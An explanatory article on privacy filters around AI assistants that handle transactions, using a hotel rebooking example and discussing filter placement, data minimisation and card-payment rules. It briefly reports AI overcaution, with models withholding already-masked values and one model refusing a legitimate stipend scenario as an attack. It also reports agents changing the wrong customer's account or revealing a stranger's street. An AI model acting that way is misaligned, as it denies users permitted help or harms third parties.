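# When privacy filters remove the data a task needs: identifiers in AI assistants that handle transactions

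## What privacy filters do in an assistant that handles transactions

An AI assistant that handles transactions is a chat or voice program, built on a large language model, that can act in other computer systems, such as by moving bookings, paying bills or looking up accounts. It uses identifiers, which are values that point to a person, account or record, such as a name, a booking reference or a card number. Companies often put a privacy filter around the assistant. This software detects identifiers in text, speech or images and stops or changes them before they go further. Over-filtering happens when the filter suppresses a value that the user's task needs, whether or not the value is sensitive.

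For example, a hotel guest, Ms Brandt, wants to arrive a week later than planned. She messages the assistant on the hotel's website with her surname, ten-digit booking reference, email address and new date. The later stay costs $60 more, so she includes her card number and security code. The filter replaces every identifier with a label. It replaces the booking reference with [PHONE] because ten digits in a row look like a US phone number. The assistant now has no way to find the booking, so it asks for the reference. Brandt types it again, and the filter removes it again. The assistant apologises and asks a second time, and she closes the chat window.

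*Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, training material from the customer-service software company Salesforce, gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of a sales order. The ten-digit order number matches the pattern of a phone number, so the filter hides it from the model. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, described similar trouble in a live system. Filters occasionally blocked or altered customers' phone numbers, after which text messages went out with wrong or default values. This is one developer's complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Salesforce's decision about its own product is stronger evidence. According to *LLM Data Masking*, the company turned masking off for Agentforce, its line of AI agents, because masking slowed the agents down and many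 customers saw less accurate answers.

Two studies have measured how privacy filters affect task success, but on other kinds of work, so neither gives a failure rate for hotel chats. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) gave four models 200 synthetic tasks involving file paths and credentials. Three models completed every task with the raw data and the fourth completed 93.5%, but with generic redaction each model completed only 2.5%. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) found that assistants that operate a phone by reading its screen succeeded more often when the filter let through the private values a task depended on, but still less often than with nothing masked.

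### The path of a message

The code of the web page on Brandt's screen holds the full text of her message. From there the message usually goes to a chat server run by the hotel or its supplier, passing through the filter on the way.

Designers have four main ways to treat an identifier. Blocking rejects the whole message or reply that contains it. Masking replaces all or part of the identifier with a label or symbols, so the value cannot be recovered, as happened to Brandt's reference. Tokenization replaces the identifier with a substitute that an authorised component can turn back into the value. In an example from LangChain, a toolkit for building assistants, the model works on redacted text while the customer-lookup tool receives the original social security number. A secure channel lets the user provide a value by a separate route, so the assistant does not receive it. For example, AWS,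 Amazon's cloud business, offers forms inside a chat window, and what the user enters in them bypasses normal chat processing.

The filtered text goes to the model, often on another company's servers. The model cannot access the booking directly, so it writes tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. The first would request the booking record that matches a surname and a reference. If the model copies [PHONE] into that request instead of the reference, the booking system finds nothing. With the real reference, the system returns the room, the dates, the rate and probably the guest's contact details, so new identifiers are sent back towards the model. A second tool call changes the dates. A third starts the $60 charge, for which the payment system has to get the card details from somewhere.

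Most of these steps leave copies. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, follow the contents of a prompt into the model provider's systems, the application's own logs and developers' debugging traces. If the assistant can't complete the task, a human agent in the contact centre may take over and read the chat so far. Google Cloud lets a company set redaction separately for virtual and human agents, and can give the human agents a "Show redacted" button, which they could click to read Brandt's reference.

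### Where a filter can sit

The earliest place a privacy filter can run is the browser. Salesforce's *Block Sensitive Data in a Chat Session* describes an older chat product in which a company supplied a text pattern and the software replaced any match before it left the user's device. Servers never received the original value, so they could not leak it. But a filter that matches patterns in the browser has no access to the hotel's records, so it cannot check whether ten digits belong to a live booking.

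A filter at the chat gateway processes messages on the server before anyone reads them. Amazon's contact-centre service, Amazon Connect, added one in November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Chat now supports in-flight data redaction and message processing* (2025). Bots and humans both receive the changed message, so a wrong removal affects the assistant and any employee who takes over. The service keeps the unprocessed transcript in a separate storage folder, according to AWS's *Enable in-flight sensitive data redaction and message processing*. The hotel can choose whether the service delivers or suppresses the original message if processing fails. Tool calls to the booking system are not sent as chat messages, so a chat gateway does not check them.

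Developers can also put the filter in the application code that surrounds the model. This code handles the user's text, the model's replies, the tool calls and the results, and could in principle filter all of them. By default, LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* (PII stands for personally identifiable information) checks only the user's input, and developers must turn on the checks for model output and tool results. Xia and Park prefer this position because software here can hide a value before the text goes to the provider and restore it before a tool runs.

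The next candidate is the platform that hosts the model. Amazon Bedrock, through which companies use models from several developers, has a filter that can block or mask identifiers in prompts and replies. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* states that the filter does not check the values that the model writes into tool calls or the results that tools send back. The filter can therefore mask an email address that Brandt types but let the same address reach the model when a tool returns her booking record. If the hotel logs model requests, the log keeps the original request, including the card number, even when the filter has masked it.

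Developers also train the model itself to be careful with personal data, so it may decline to repeat or use a value that every filter let through. It can draw on the whole conversation but cannot verify who is typing. The model's caution can also be unnecessary. In a demonstration in Strathweb's *PII guardrails for .NET applications* (2026), a model summarised a customer record and declined to share the social security number, although a filter had already replaced the number with a placeholder. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that instructing models to be more discreet reduced leaks but made them worse at their assigned tasks.

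The last type of filter, the log scrubber, removes sensitive data from the records but leaves the live conversation unchanged. Google's chatbot builder Dialogflow has a "Redact in log" option, described in Google Cloud's *How to keep sensitive data out of your chatbots*. Amazon's scrubber for calls starts only after the contact ends, and AWS's *How do I automatically redact PII from Amazon Connect call transcripts* warns that it does not stop an employee from hearing a card number during the call. A log scrubber cannot break the guest's task, because the model has already used the value by the time the scrubber deletes it. *PII and secrets redaction*, from the monitoring company Grafana, describes two separate layers, one that cleans exported records and another that works on requests before each model call. If the hotel were worried only about its own logs, the first layer would be enough,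 and the assistant could have changed Brandt's dates.

### What the filters guard against

Another major concern for hotels is what the model provider stores. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. With OpenAI's approval, customers can use "zero data retention", under which it keeps neither prompts nor replies. Anthropic's standard terms for business users of its API are similar. It promises to delete data within 30 days, with exceptions that include legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy (*How long do you store my organization's data?*).

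A contract with a model provider can give part of the protection that a filter gives. When Salesforce turned masking off for its agents, it named its zero-retention agreements with model providers as the first line of defence. Such agreements no longer cover every model. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them, and Anthropic rules out zero data retention in any workspace with access to them. A company that wants to use one of these models therefore has more reason to filter than it had a year ago. In August, by contrast, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed automated safety checks that work across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content.

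The company's own copies of the data also create risk. A thief who breaks into the hotel's log store gets everything in it, and a card number stored with its security code is among the most damaging things to find there. Each copy also brings legal duties. Yashwant and colleagues name the European Union's GDPR, California's CCPA and India's data protection act, which require a company to protect personal data everywhere it is stored and eventually delete it. Card-industry rules add further duties, including a ban on keeping the security code after the payment is authorised.

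Data can also reach the wrong person, as in a ChatGPT glitch, cited by Xia and Park, that showed some users the titles of other people's chats. An assistant may also open the wrong record, and filtering can make this more likely. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a standard test of retail assistants. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then tried a lookup that also asked for the user's street and returned an account only on a match. With this extra identifier, task completion stayed close to its level with a single customer. If a filter strips Brandt's reference and email but leaves her surname, the hotel's assistant has to look her up by name and, like the retail assistants, may open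 another customer's record.

### Precision and recall

Vendors and researchers usually describe a filter by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are identifiers of the kind the filter targets. Recall is the share of all such identifiers in the text that the filter catches. Suppose guests type 50 card numbers into the hotel's chat in a day. The filter flags 60 strings as card numbers, and 48 of them are. Its precision is 48/60, or 80%, and its recall is 48/50, or 96%. The two card numbers it missed go on to the model. The twelve false alarms are booking references, loyalty numbers and similar strings, and some of the guests who typed them can no longer complete their requests. A stricter setting would catch more card numbers but would usually also raise more false alarms.

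Published figures look better than this. For Privacy Filter, a small model that companies can run on their own machines, OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on a public benchmark, or 96.79% and 98.08% after it corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. Even with the corrected labels, about three in every hundred flagged items were false alarms. Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés. The design that used only text patterns and a rule to remove the applicant's known name caught 88.9% of the personal values but missed every referee's name. The three designs that added a language-processing model caught all the personal values. All four designs kept the 600 business terms they were supposed to keep, but the researchers had first given the model-based designs a list of exceptions because the name detector mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.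 The résumés were short and uniform, and the researchers expect misses on real text.

High precision and recall would not be enough to get Brandt her new dates. A filter that mistakes her booking reference for a phone number makes a detection error, which better precision would help to fix. A filter makes a policy error when it correctly recognises an identifier but removes it at a point where the task needs it. Precision and recall count that removal as a success. Privacy reviews tend to miss policy errors too because, as tianpan.co's *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through* (2026) argues, reviewers check what leaves the company's boundary and not what the assistant still needs to work. AWS's instructions for Bedrock suggest booking IDs as a possible use for a custom pattern. If the hotel set that pattern to mask, its filter could score 100% on precision and recall, but no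 guest could change a booking by typing its reference into the chat.

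## When a task needs an identifier, and which part of the system needs it

The hotel has to find Ms Brandt's booking before it can move it, so the task needs her booking reference or another detail that identifies the record. The booking system has to receive that detail, but the language model only has to make sure it gets there, which it can often do without reading it. A designer who overlooks this difference may remove the reference from the whole system because the model can work without it, or may let every component read it because the task needs it.

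### A test for necessity

An identifier is task-necessary if the system cannot complete the user's task correctly without it. If the assistant moves another guest's booking instead of Brandt's, it has not completed the task correctly. A designer can test whether an identifier is necessary by deleting it from the whole system, changing nothing else and running the task. To learn which component needs it, the designer can restore it and then hide it from one component at a time. If Brandt's dates still change when the model gets only a placeholder for the booking reference, the model did not need to read the reference itself.

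Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned this idea into a search problem. For each sensitive item in a message, their software can keep it, replace it with something vaguer or delete it. It looks for the altered message x′ that solves

maximise Priv(x′), subject to Util(R(F(x′))) ≥ γ

Here Priv measures privacy, F is the model, Util measures the quality of the result and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. R is the software step that restores the original values in the model's output. Quality is measured after R, so a value that the model only repeats counts as unneeded.

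On real chat messages, GPT-5 did acceptable work with 85.7% of the sensitive items deleted and another 8.6% made vaguer. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% of them intact, so which items are necessary depends on the model as well as the task. None of these chats involved a booking system, so the percentages are weak evidence about booking references. Designers can learn more from the finding that models were poor at predicting which items they needed and tended to choose vaguer wording where deletion would have worked. That is a reason to decide in advance which items each kind of task needs, rather than leave the decision to the model during a conversation.

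Testing values one at a time can miss cases where the task needs at least one of several. If the hotel can search by reference or by email address, deleting either one does no harm, so both look unneeded, but a filter that removed both would break the task. Zhou and colleagues' search avoids this by starting from a message with as much detail removed as possible and restoring detail until the task works.

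A task may also need a value only in a less exact form. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines information sent to a cloud model as over-disclosed if the model's subtask doesn't need it in any form, or if the message gives more detail than the subtask needs. The paper's software runs on the user's device and checks what a small local model is about to send to a larger one in the cloud. To find a dentist, the cloud model needs the kind of treatment and a rough location. The exact address and the insurance number stay in a table on the device, and the local model uses them later to make the booking.

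In 100 medical-booking tasks, *PRIVSCOPE* cut an attacker's re-identification success rate from 64.3% to 23.1%, while task success stayed close to the unprotected level on two of the three cloud models. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) found in *SPILLAGE* that shopping agents on Amazon and eBay succeeded up to 17.9% more often when the researchers removed personal details the task didn't need.

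Brandt wants to look something up by an exact identifier, a kind of task that Seeam and colleagues leave out. Their definition still applies to her, but its second part is of little use because a booking reference has no vaguer form that works. A home address can be made less specific and still be useful, while searching for the first four digits of a booking reference finds nothing. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the system receive the whole reference.

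### Passing a value on and finding a record

In the simplest case, the system passes an identifier on unchanged. Brandt's email address has to reach the program that sends her confirmation, and her card number has to reach the payment system. The model can handle both without the actual characters, because a placeholder can show that a value exists, what kind it is and which one to use if there are several. But if Brandt gives two email addresses and says "use my work one", the model may need the part after the @ sign to choose the right one.

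Models that can read private details may pass on more of them than a tool needs. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three older models 20 everyday requests, and 81–88% of the resulting tool calls contained private details that the tool did not need. One call to a weather service included a full street address and mentioned a cardiology appointment, though the service needed only the city. Telling the models to protect privacy still left unneeded details in 36–76% of calls. Withholding Brandt's card number from the model prevents it from copying the number into a "special requests" field.

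The booking system needs the complete, exact reference to find a record, but the model can work with a stand-in if other software can replace it with the real reference before the search runs.

Letting the model read the booking reference can help when guests make mistakes. Guests type the letter O for a zero, or correct themselves halfway through reading a number aloud, and a language model is good at working out what they meant. A booking reference is also much less useful to a thief than a card number. Where guests often give references by voice, letting the model read them is probably worth the privacy risk.

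The model does not need to handle the reference again after the first lookup. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents on a utility company's billing line, the software records which account the caller has verified. Later tools act on that account and ignore any account number the model supplies.

### Telling two guests apart

If two guests with the surname Brandt are due in the same week and the filter has removed the reference, some part of the system has to compare their records with a detail that the right guest can give. Zhao and colleagues ran a same-name experiment on tau-bench, a retail test whose lookup returns only the first match. Earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the added customer with the same name came first in the database, and never when the right customer did, so the errors depended on the order of the two rows.

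Newer models did little better. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. In separate tests, both models opened a second record whenever the search results mentioned one, but this lookup mentioned none. Zhao and colleagues also proved that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one customer matches or two, the agent cannot be more careful in the second case before it asks a question. Telling the agents to do only what the user's words authorised reduced the wrong changes made without warning only slightly, from 211 to 189 in 1,131 conversations.

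The researchers then changed the lookup. In the runs below, the simulated customer knew their own street and would give it if asked. The "Data revealed" column counts complete values, such as another customer's email or full address, and the next column counts cases where the agent mentioned the other customer's street.

| What the lookup returned | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Other customer's street named | Task completed |
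|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching customer (no double) | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match only, with the wrong customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer's street matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The masked lookup is nearly as good as the street check when judged by wrong changes and completed tasks. But it hid only part of the house number and left the street name, which is more revealing, visible. Agents saw entries such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street", and many read both aloud so that the customer could choose. In nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could happen, a customer learned the street of a stranger with the same name. Models differed a great deal. GPT-6.1 sol named the other street in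 31 of 37 conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in one.

With the street check, the agent never sees the other customer's record, because the lookup compares the streets itself. This design guarantees the zeros when the customer is truthful, so the more informative result is that completion did not suffer. Agents could also see from the check which detail to ask for, and the experiment does not show how much that helped. Only the lookup needs the full street, since the model could ask for it and pass on a placeholder for the answer.

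A privacy filter that uses a fixed rule to determine which data is necessary could undo this repair. When a tool's description does not state the minimum data for each field, Li and Xu's software treats required fields as necessary and deletes private data from optional ones. The street was an optional field in Zhao and colleagues' lookup, so if the two systems were combined without such a description, the software would probably delete the one detail that distinguishes the two customers.

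### Computing on a value

Some tasks need an answer that depends on an identifier. A hotel with a minimum check-in age of 21 needs Brandt's date of birth only to find out whether she is old enough. A discount for local residents depends on the country in her address. If the hotel charges cards at checkout, it needs to know whether hers will expire before then. In each case the model needs only a property of the value, often a yes or no, which ordinary code can work out and pass on.

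When a yes-or-no answer isn't enough, a less precise version of the data may be. Seeam and colleagues divide locations into levels of precision, from region to city to neighbourhood to exact address, and dates from month to exact day. They run trial tasks in advance and record the least precise level that still gives a usable answer. The level has to suit the task, though. "Sometime in March" might be enough to find a dentist, but the hotel needs Brandt's exact arrival date.

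This approach fails when nobody has foreseen the question. An "over 21" flag doesn't help if Brandt asks whether her son will still qualify for the under-12 rate on the new dates. A tool that calculates a guest's age on a given day would provide the answer without showing the model a date of birth. If the hotel has no such tool, either the model reads the date of birth or a member of staff answers the question.

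### Proving who the guest is

A booking reference shows which booking someone means, but not that the booking is theirs, since anyone who has seen the confirmation email could copy it. To verify a guest, some part of the system has to compare the person's answer with the hotel's records, and designers differ on whether the model should do this.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests a fictional bank's voice agent, which itself compares callers' answers with the account records. The caller gives the last four digits of a card, then a name and either an address or a phone number. The agent opens the account to check the answers and must reveal nothing until they match. The model can therefore see the stored answers before the caller is verified, and the bank relies on the model to follow its instructions.

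The billing agent in *VAmoS Part Deux* sends the caller's answers to a verification tool. The tool returns only whether the details match and, after a failure, how many attempts remain. It locks after three failures. The model needs only the result, so it has no stored answers to leak. It could still make something up, for example by telling the caller that the postal code was wrong even though the tool doesn't report which detail failed.

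### Whether a flow is proper

A task may need a value that the person asking for it has no right to see. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a standard that covers such cases, under which sharing information respects privacy when it follows the setting's norms about what people may reveal and how others may pass it on. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it moves. Those conditions, which she calls the transmission principle, might be consent, confidentiality or a legal duty.

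When Brandt pays the extra $60, she sends her own card number to a payment processor for a charge she has agreed to. If a copy also goes to the model provider's logs, the sender, subject and type of information are the same, but the recipient is different and Brandt may never have agreed to the copying. A filter that only searches for card numbers checks one of the five conditions. Nissenbaum is also inclined to add a sixth condition, how the recipient uses the information, as her collaborator Anupam Datta had urged. It would cover a hotel that collects an address for billing and later uses it for advertising.

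Nissenbaum argues that a proper flow of information does not reduce privacy, so protecting privacy does not mean stopping or minimising the flow, and there is nothing to trade against usefulness. This is a good argument against a filter that blocks every card number, but it is incomplete for an engineer, because a thief can steal a card number from a log however properly it got there. The necessity test is stricter, and the GDPR has a similar rule limiting companies to the data that a stated purpose requires. A careful designer would check both that the flow is proper and that the data is necessary.

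In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) examined cases where the two tests give different answers. They had language models play two people in a chat, one of whom had a social security number, bank account number or home address that the other wanted. In some scenarios, nothing in the conversation called for the information. In others, a real process required it but the wrong person asked, such as a fellow student asking for bank details that a billing office needed for a refund. They also included cases where sharing was right, such as a delivery team asking for an address after a purchase or a university officer asking for bank details to pay a stipend.

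With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the holder shared the information in all 27 conversations where it should have, but also in 16 of the 27 where the need was real and the recipient was wrong. It never shared the information when the asker had no relevant role and the conversation didn't call for it. A real need seems to make people, or at least models playing people, less careful about who is asking. When the researchers gave the holder a sceptical personality, wrongful sharing fell from 16 conversations to 12, but the holder refused 5 of the 27 rightful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the roles, even in the stipend case, which it described as a social engineering attack.

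The samples are small, since each 27 comes from three repeats of nine scenarios, and the models played people, not assistants or filters. The scoring is still worth copying. A holder who always refuses gets a perfect score in every scenario where sharing is wrong and zero where sharing is right. A test of privacy filters that leaves out rightful requests would give a perfect score to a filter that blocks everything.

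The choice of standard also affects software that checks an agent's messages before they go out. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, ran one such checker on 389 office and messaging tasks and changed only the criterion it applied. Without the checker, agents leaked protected information in 46.8% of tasks. The rate fell to 26.5% when the criterion was whether a detail was personal information about someone else, to 19.7% when it was whether the task needed the detail, and to 17.8% when it was whether the information flow was proper. Helpfulness barely changed. The gap between the last two is small, and the tasks came from a test set built around contextual integrity, which may have favoured the last criterion. The larger gap between judging by type of information and judging by what the task needs is harder to attribute to the test set.

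### Hard cases

Many systems mask all but the last four digits of a card number. If Brandt has two cards on file, the model needs those digits to ask which one she wants to use, while the payment system needs the full number or a stored link to it. But *VAmoS Part Deux* accepts the same four digits as a security answer, alongside the account number and full name. If a company with that rule leaves the digits visible in its transcripts, it exposes one of its security answers to anyone who reads them. Changing the rule is a better fix than masking the digits too, because customers will always need some way to say which card they mean.

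A date of birth often serves as a password. The bank agent in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) must verify any two of a customer's date of birth, email, phone number and address before it opens an account, and a name or user ID is not enough. In a sample call from *IHBench* (2026), another test of voice agents, a caller who has already given a case number asks why the agent also wants a date of birth. The case number finds the record but doesn't show who is calling. A date of birth is only weak proof of that, because relatives and employers know it. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that anyone who knows the street can pass their street check, so a real company would need proper authentication as well.

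Masking can make a date-of-birth check accept the wrong person. If the model does the comparison and the filter replaces both the caller's answer and the stored date with [DATE_OF_BIRTH], the two match whatever the caller said. A model that treated matching labels as matching dates would let an impostor in. A verification tool that receives the real values avoids the problem.

Finally, suppose Brandt adds a colleague, Mr Osei, to her room, and the hotel has to record the passport number of every foreign guest. She types his number into the chat. The registration system needs the full number, but the model needs at most his nationality. A filter that looks for other people's personal information would probably block the number, while one based on what the task needs would let it through to the registration system. Whether passing it on is proper depends on whether Osei gave Brandt the number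 for this purpose, which the assistant cannot check. People labelling the case for a filter might disagree about it. The hotel could avoid the question by sending Osei a form to fill in himself.

A month later, Brandt asks the assistant to read Osei's passport number back to her. The number and its owner are the same, but the recipient is now Brandt and the registration is finished, so the assistant should refuse. A filter that checks only the type of information would treat both messages alike. The hotel needs one rule for passport numbers sent to the registration system and another for passport numbers in the assistant's replies.

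## What card-payment rules require, and how health and data-protection rules differ

The hotel cannot decide alone where the card number and security code in Ms Brandt's message may go, because it agreed to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in order to accept cards. The standard does not ban card numbers from chat, although a company that receives them that way takes on a lot of work. It is often misread as containing such a ban, which would justify a filter that removes every card number.

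### Who writes the standard and who enforces it

Five card companies (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa) founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2006. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) leaves the decision about who must follow it to the organisations that run compliance programmes, such as the card networks and the acquirers. An acquirer is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for a merchant. The networks' rules bind the acquirers, which pass the duty on through the contracts that let merchants such as the hotel take cards. A merchant that breaks the rules can face penalties from its acquirer and, in the worst case, lose the ability to take cards. Most merchants are therefore bound to PCI DSS by contract, although Nevada has also written it into state law.

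Merchants may also have to prove that they comply. Smaller ones usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ), which comes in several versions for different ways of taking payments. The largest merchants need a Report on Compliance, a much longer document that an outside assessor usually prepares.

The current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, 51 requirements that had been only best practice became a full part of assessments after 31 March 2025. The Council began work on the next version in June 2026 by asking for comments on this one. Its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1* invites suggestions about AI in particular.

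In *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*, Revilla, the founder of the payment-software project jPOS, objects that the current text of PCI DSS does not cover AI agents. The objection is fair for the access-control rules, which are written for logins by people or conventional service accounts. The gap matters less for card data itself, because the standard covers any software that handles card data, including software that a merchant rents from another company.

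### How a card number brings systems into scope

PCI DSS protects two kinds of data. Cardholder data is the card number, the cardholder's name, the expiry date and the service code stored on the card. Sensitive authentication data is the security code, the PIN and the full contents of the magnetic stripe or its equivalent on the chip. Booking references, passport numbers and email addresses are in neither category. The standard requires protection for a name or expiry date only when it appears with a card number or is held in the environment where the merchant handles card data. The hotel therefore can't cite PCI DSS to justify removing Brandt's surname from a chat that contains no card data.

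The standard's scope is the systems, people and processes it applies to. It includes anything that stores, processes or transmits card data, anything with an unrestricted connection to those systems, and anything else that could affect the security of the data.

When Brandt sends her card number, the hotel's chat server comes into scope because it transmits the number. The privacy filter does too, because it has to read the number to remove it. If the filter misses the number, the model provider receives it, and the hotel's transcripts, debugging traces and backups may keep copies. An employee who takes over the chat and reads the number is also in scope. The standard counts audio files, images and video as storage, so a recorded phone call in which Brandt reads out her number has the same effect as a saved chat.

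Every year the hotel has to confirm which systems are in scope by finding everywhere it keeps card data and every route the data takes. In the earlier example, a filter with 96% recall let two of the day's 50 card numbers through to the model. The hotel could hardly tell an assessor that its model and transcripts never receive card data. It would have to find and delete the numbers that got through, or accept that those systems are in scope.

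If the hotel does not isolate the systems that handle cards, its whole network falls within the scope of PCI DSS. The standard recommends isolation, which it calls segmentation, but does not require it. A system counts as isolated only if an attacker who took it over still could not affect the security of the card data. An assistant that can run commands on the payment server would not count as isolated, even if it receives no card numbers.

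Revilla classes the model provider as a third-party service provider because it receives the prompts. This is one practitioner's reading, but a company that receives card numbers in prompts very likely meets the standard's definition. Revilla advises reviewing the provider's data agreement, opting out of training and considering running a model on one's own machines for the most sensitive work. The hotel, as the merchant, remains responsible for making sure that the provider protects card numbers as the standard requires. Secureframe's *FAQs PCI DSS scope evidence and common scenarios* points out that a merchant can meet Requirement 12.8, on managing suppliers, even if the supplier is not itself PCI DSS compliant, but the hotel would still have this responsibility.

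### What the hotel may keep and display

The storage rules in PCI SSC's standard differ sharply between the card number and the security code.

| Data | May a merchant store it after authorisation? | Must a merchant make stored copies unreadable? |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | Yes, but as little as possible | Yes |
| Cardholder name, expiry date, service code | Yes, with the same limit if a card number is in the same environment | No |
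| Security code, PIN, full stripe or chip data | No | Yes, with strong encryption, until authorisation is complete |

The ban in the last row, Requirement 3.3.1, applies even if a company encrypts the security code or deletes the card number that went with it. Many requirements allow a company to design its own way of reaching the same goal, but this one does not, according to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard with added advice. Only card issuers and companies that support them may keep such data, and only if they have a legitimate, documented business need.

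The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 3.3.1* summarises the Council's guidance that authorisation is complete when the merchant receives a response, such as an approval or a decline. If Brandt's bank declines the $60 charge, the hotel still has to delete her code and ask her for it again before the next attempt. The guidance allows the code to stay briefly in a computer's working memory if there is a legitimate business need and nothing writes it to permanent storage. The Council added that allowance in version 4.0.1, according to PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v.4.0.1 Summary of Changes* (2024).

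Chat software usually saves the conversation so that guests can scroll back, and it usually sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one. Model providers may keep copies too, in some cases for 30 days. Authorisation takes seconds, so if the hotel sends Brandt's security code to such a provider, a copy will probably exist long after the hotel should have made the code unrecoverable. A zero-retention agreement would stop the provider from keeping a copy, but the provider would still be in scope because it would be processing card data.

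Under Requirement 3.3.1, merchants must remove the card's security code, but they can choose how. A hotel that lets guests type security codes into its chat needs software to remove them from the transcript, and a privacy filter is the obvious choice. If the hotel collects codes in a separate payment form instead, it has much less to remove, though some guests will still type their codes into the chat.

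The card number is different, because a merchant with a business need may keep it as long as the stored copy is unreadable. Acceptable methods include encryption and truncation, which permanently removes some of the digits. A plain-text transcript containing Brandt's card number breaks this rule. So does a log of original requests, unless the hotel protects it as the standard requires. Amazon Bedrock can keep such a log while masking the number on its way to the model, and the masking can stop the payment from going through.

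Under Requirement 3.4.1, staff may see at most the first six or eight digits of a card number, which identify the issuer, and the last four, unless their work requires more. The assistant can therefore refer to a saved card by its last four digits, and a filter that removes those too goes further than the rule requires. The Council calls this partial display "masking", even when the full number remains in storage. If a filter permanently removes the digits, that is closer to what the Council calls "truncation".

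### Card numbers in chat

PCI DSS Requirement 4.2.2 requires strong cryptography to protect primary account numbers (PANs, the industry's term for card numbers) sent by "end-user messaging technologies". The belief that PCI DSS bans card numbers from chat probably comes from this requirement. FAQ 1085, PCI SSC's *Can unencrypted PANs be sent over e-mail, instant messaging, SMS, or chat?* (2025), answers no. Someone who read only that answer, and read it quickly, could conclude that no card number may ever appear in a chat.

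The word "unencrypted" in the title matters because PCI DSS does not stop a company from requesting or receiving cardholder data by chat, according to PCI SSC's FAQ 1310, *Are entities allowed to request that cardholder data be provided* (2025), which the Council updated that August. The company must protect the channel under all the requirements that apply, and the systems behind the channel come into scope. PCI SSC (2014) had already given essentially the same answer in November of that year.

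The hotel's website can encrypt messages between Brandt's browser and the chat server, but the hotel would also have to protect the card number at every later step, including the connection to the model provider. Text messages are harder to make compliant because ordinary SMS has no end-to-end encryption and passes through phone companies that the hotel does not control.

WithPCI's *4.2.2 PAN is secured with strong cryptography whenever it is sent* shows how a rule about encryption can turn into a rule about filtering. The page reproduces the requirement and the Council's advice that companies should consider sending card numbers through messaging systems only when they have a defined business need. The website's own list of ways to comply begins with blocking card numbers in those systems. Blocking satisfies the requirement because it prevents card numbers from being sent unprotected. But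 a compliance officer who copied that entry into company policy would create a ban that the Council did not issue.

The requirement also applies when a customer asks a company to send them a card number. If Brandt asks the assistant to read back the full number on file, the hotel must still protect it.

FAQ 1310 covers only cardholder data, which, as the Council defines it, does not include the security code. The standard warns against treating the two terms as interchangeable, so the hotel should not rely on FAQ 1310 as permission to ask for security codes in chat. The standard allows merchants to hold a code before authorisation if they encrypt it. As soon as the bank replied, however, the hotel would have to erase the code from every system that had copied the message, which would be difficult in practice.

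### When a guest sends card details unasked

The hotel did not ask Brandt for her card details. In this situation, PCI SSC's FAQ 1157, *What should a merchant do if cardholder data is accidentally received* (October 2012), lets merchants either bring the channel into scope and secure it or take measures to stop customers from using it for card data. Under the note to Requirement 4.2.2, a merchant that chooses the second option must also delete the data it received. Eckoh's *Pause and Resume PCI DSS V4*, a vendor's leaflet, quotes a passage from version 4.0.1 that extends the choice to sensitive authentication data, which includes Brandt's security code.

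A privacy filter suits the second course because it can remove the card number as the message arrives, before the number reaches the model or the transcript. But deletion has to include every copy. A hotel that relied on Amazon Connect's redaction alone would still have Brandt's card number and security code in the unprocessed transcript.

Replies can spread the data further. FAQ 1157 advises staff who receive card details by email not to reply with the original message attached. It says to remove the card data first or contact the customer another way. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it confirms a card number by repeating it in the chat.

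The hotel also has to keep this from happening again, and a filter that works silently does little to prevent it. If the filter replaces Brandt's number with [CARD] and the assistant replies that it needs a card number to continue, she will type it again. By then the hotel will have requested card data through the chat, so it can no longer describe the number as unsolicited. The FAQ encourages merchants to tell customers about their secure ways to pay. The assistant could tell Brandt that the hotel has deleted her card details and give her a link to a payment form so that she can finish changing her booking.

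### The Council's guidance on AI

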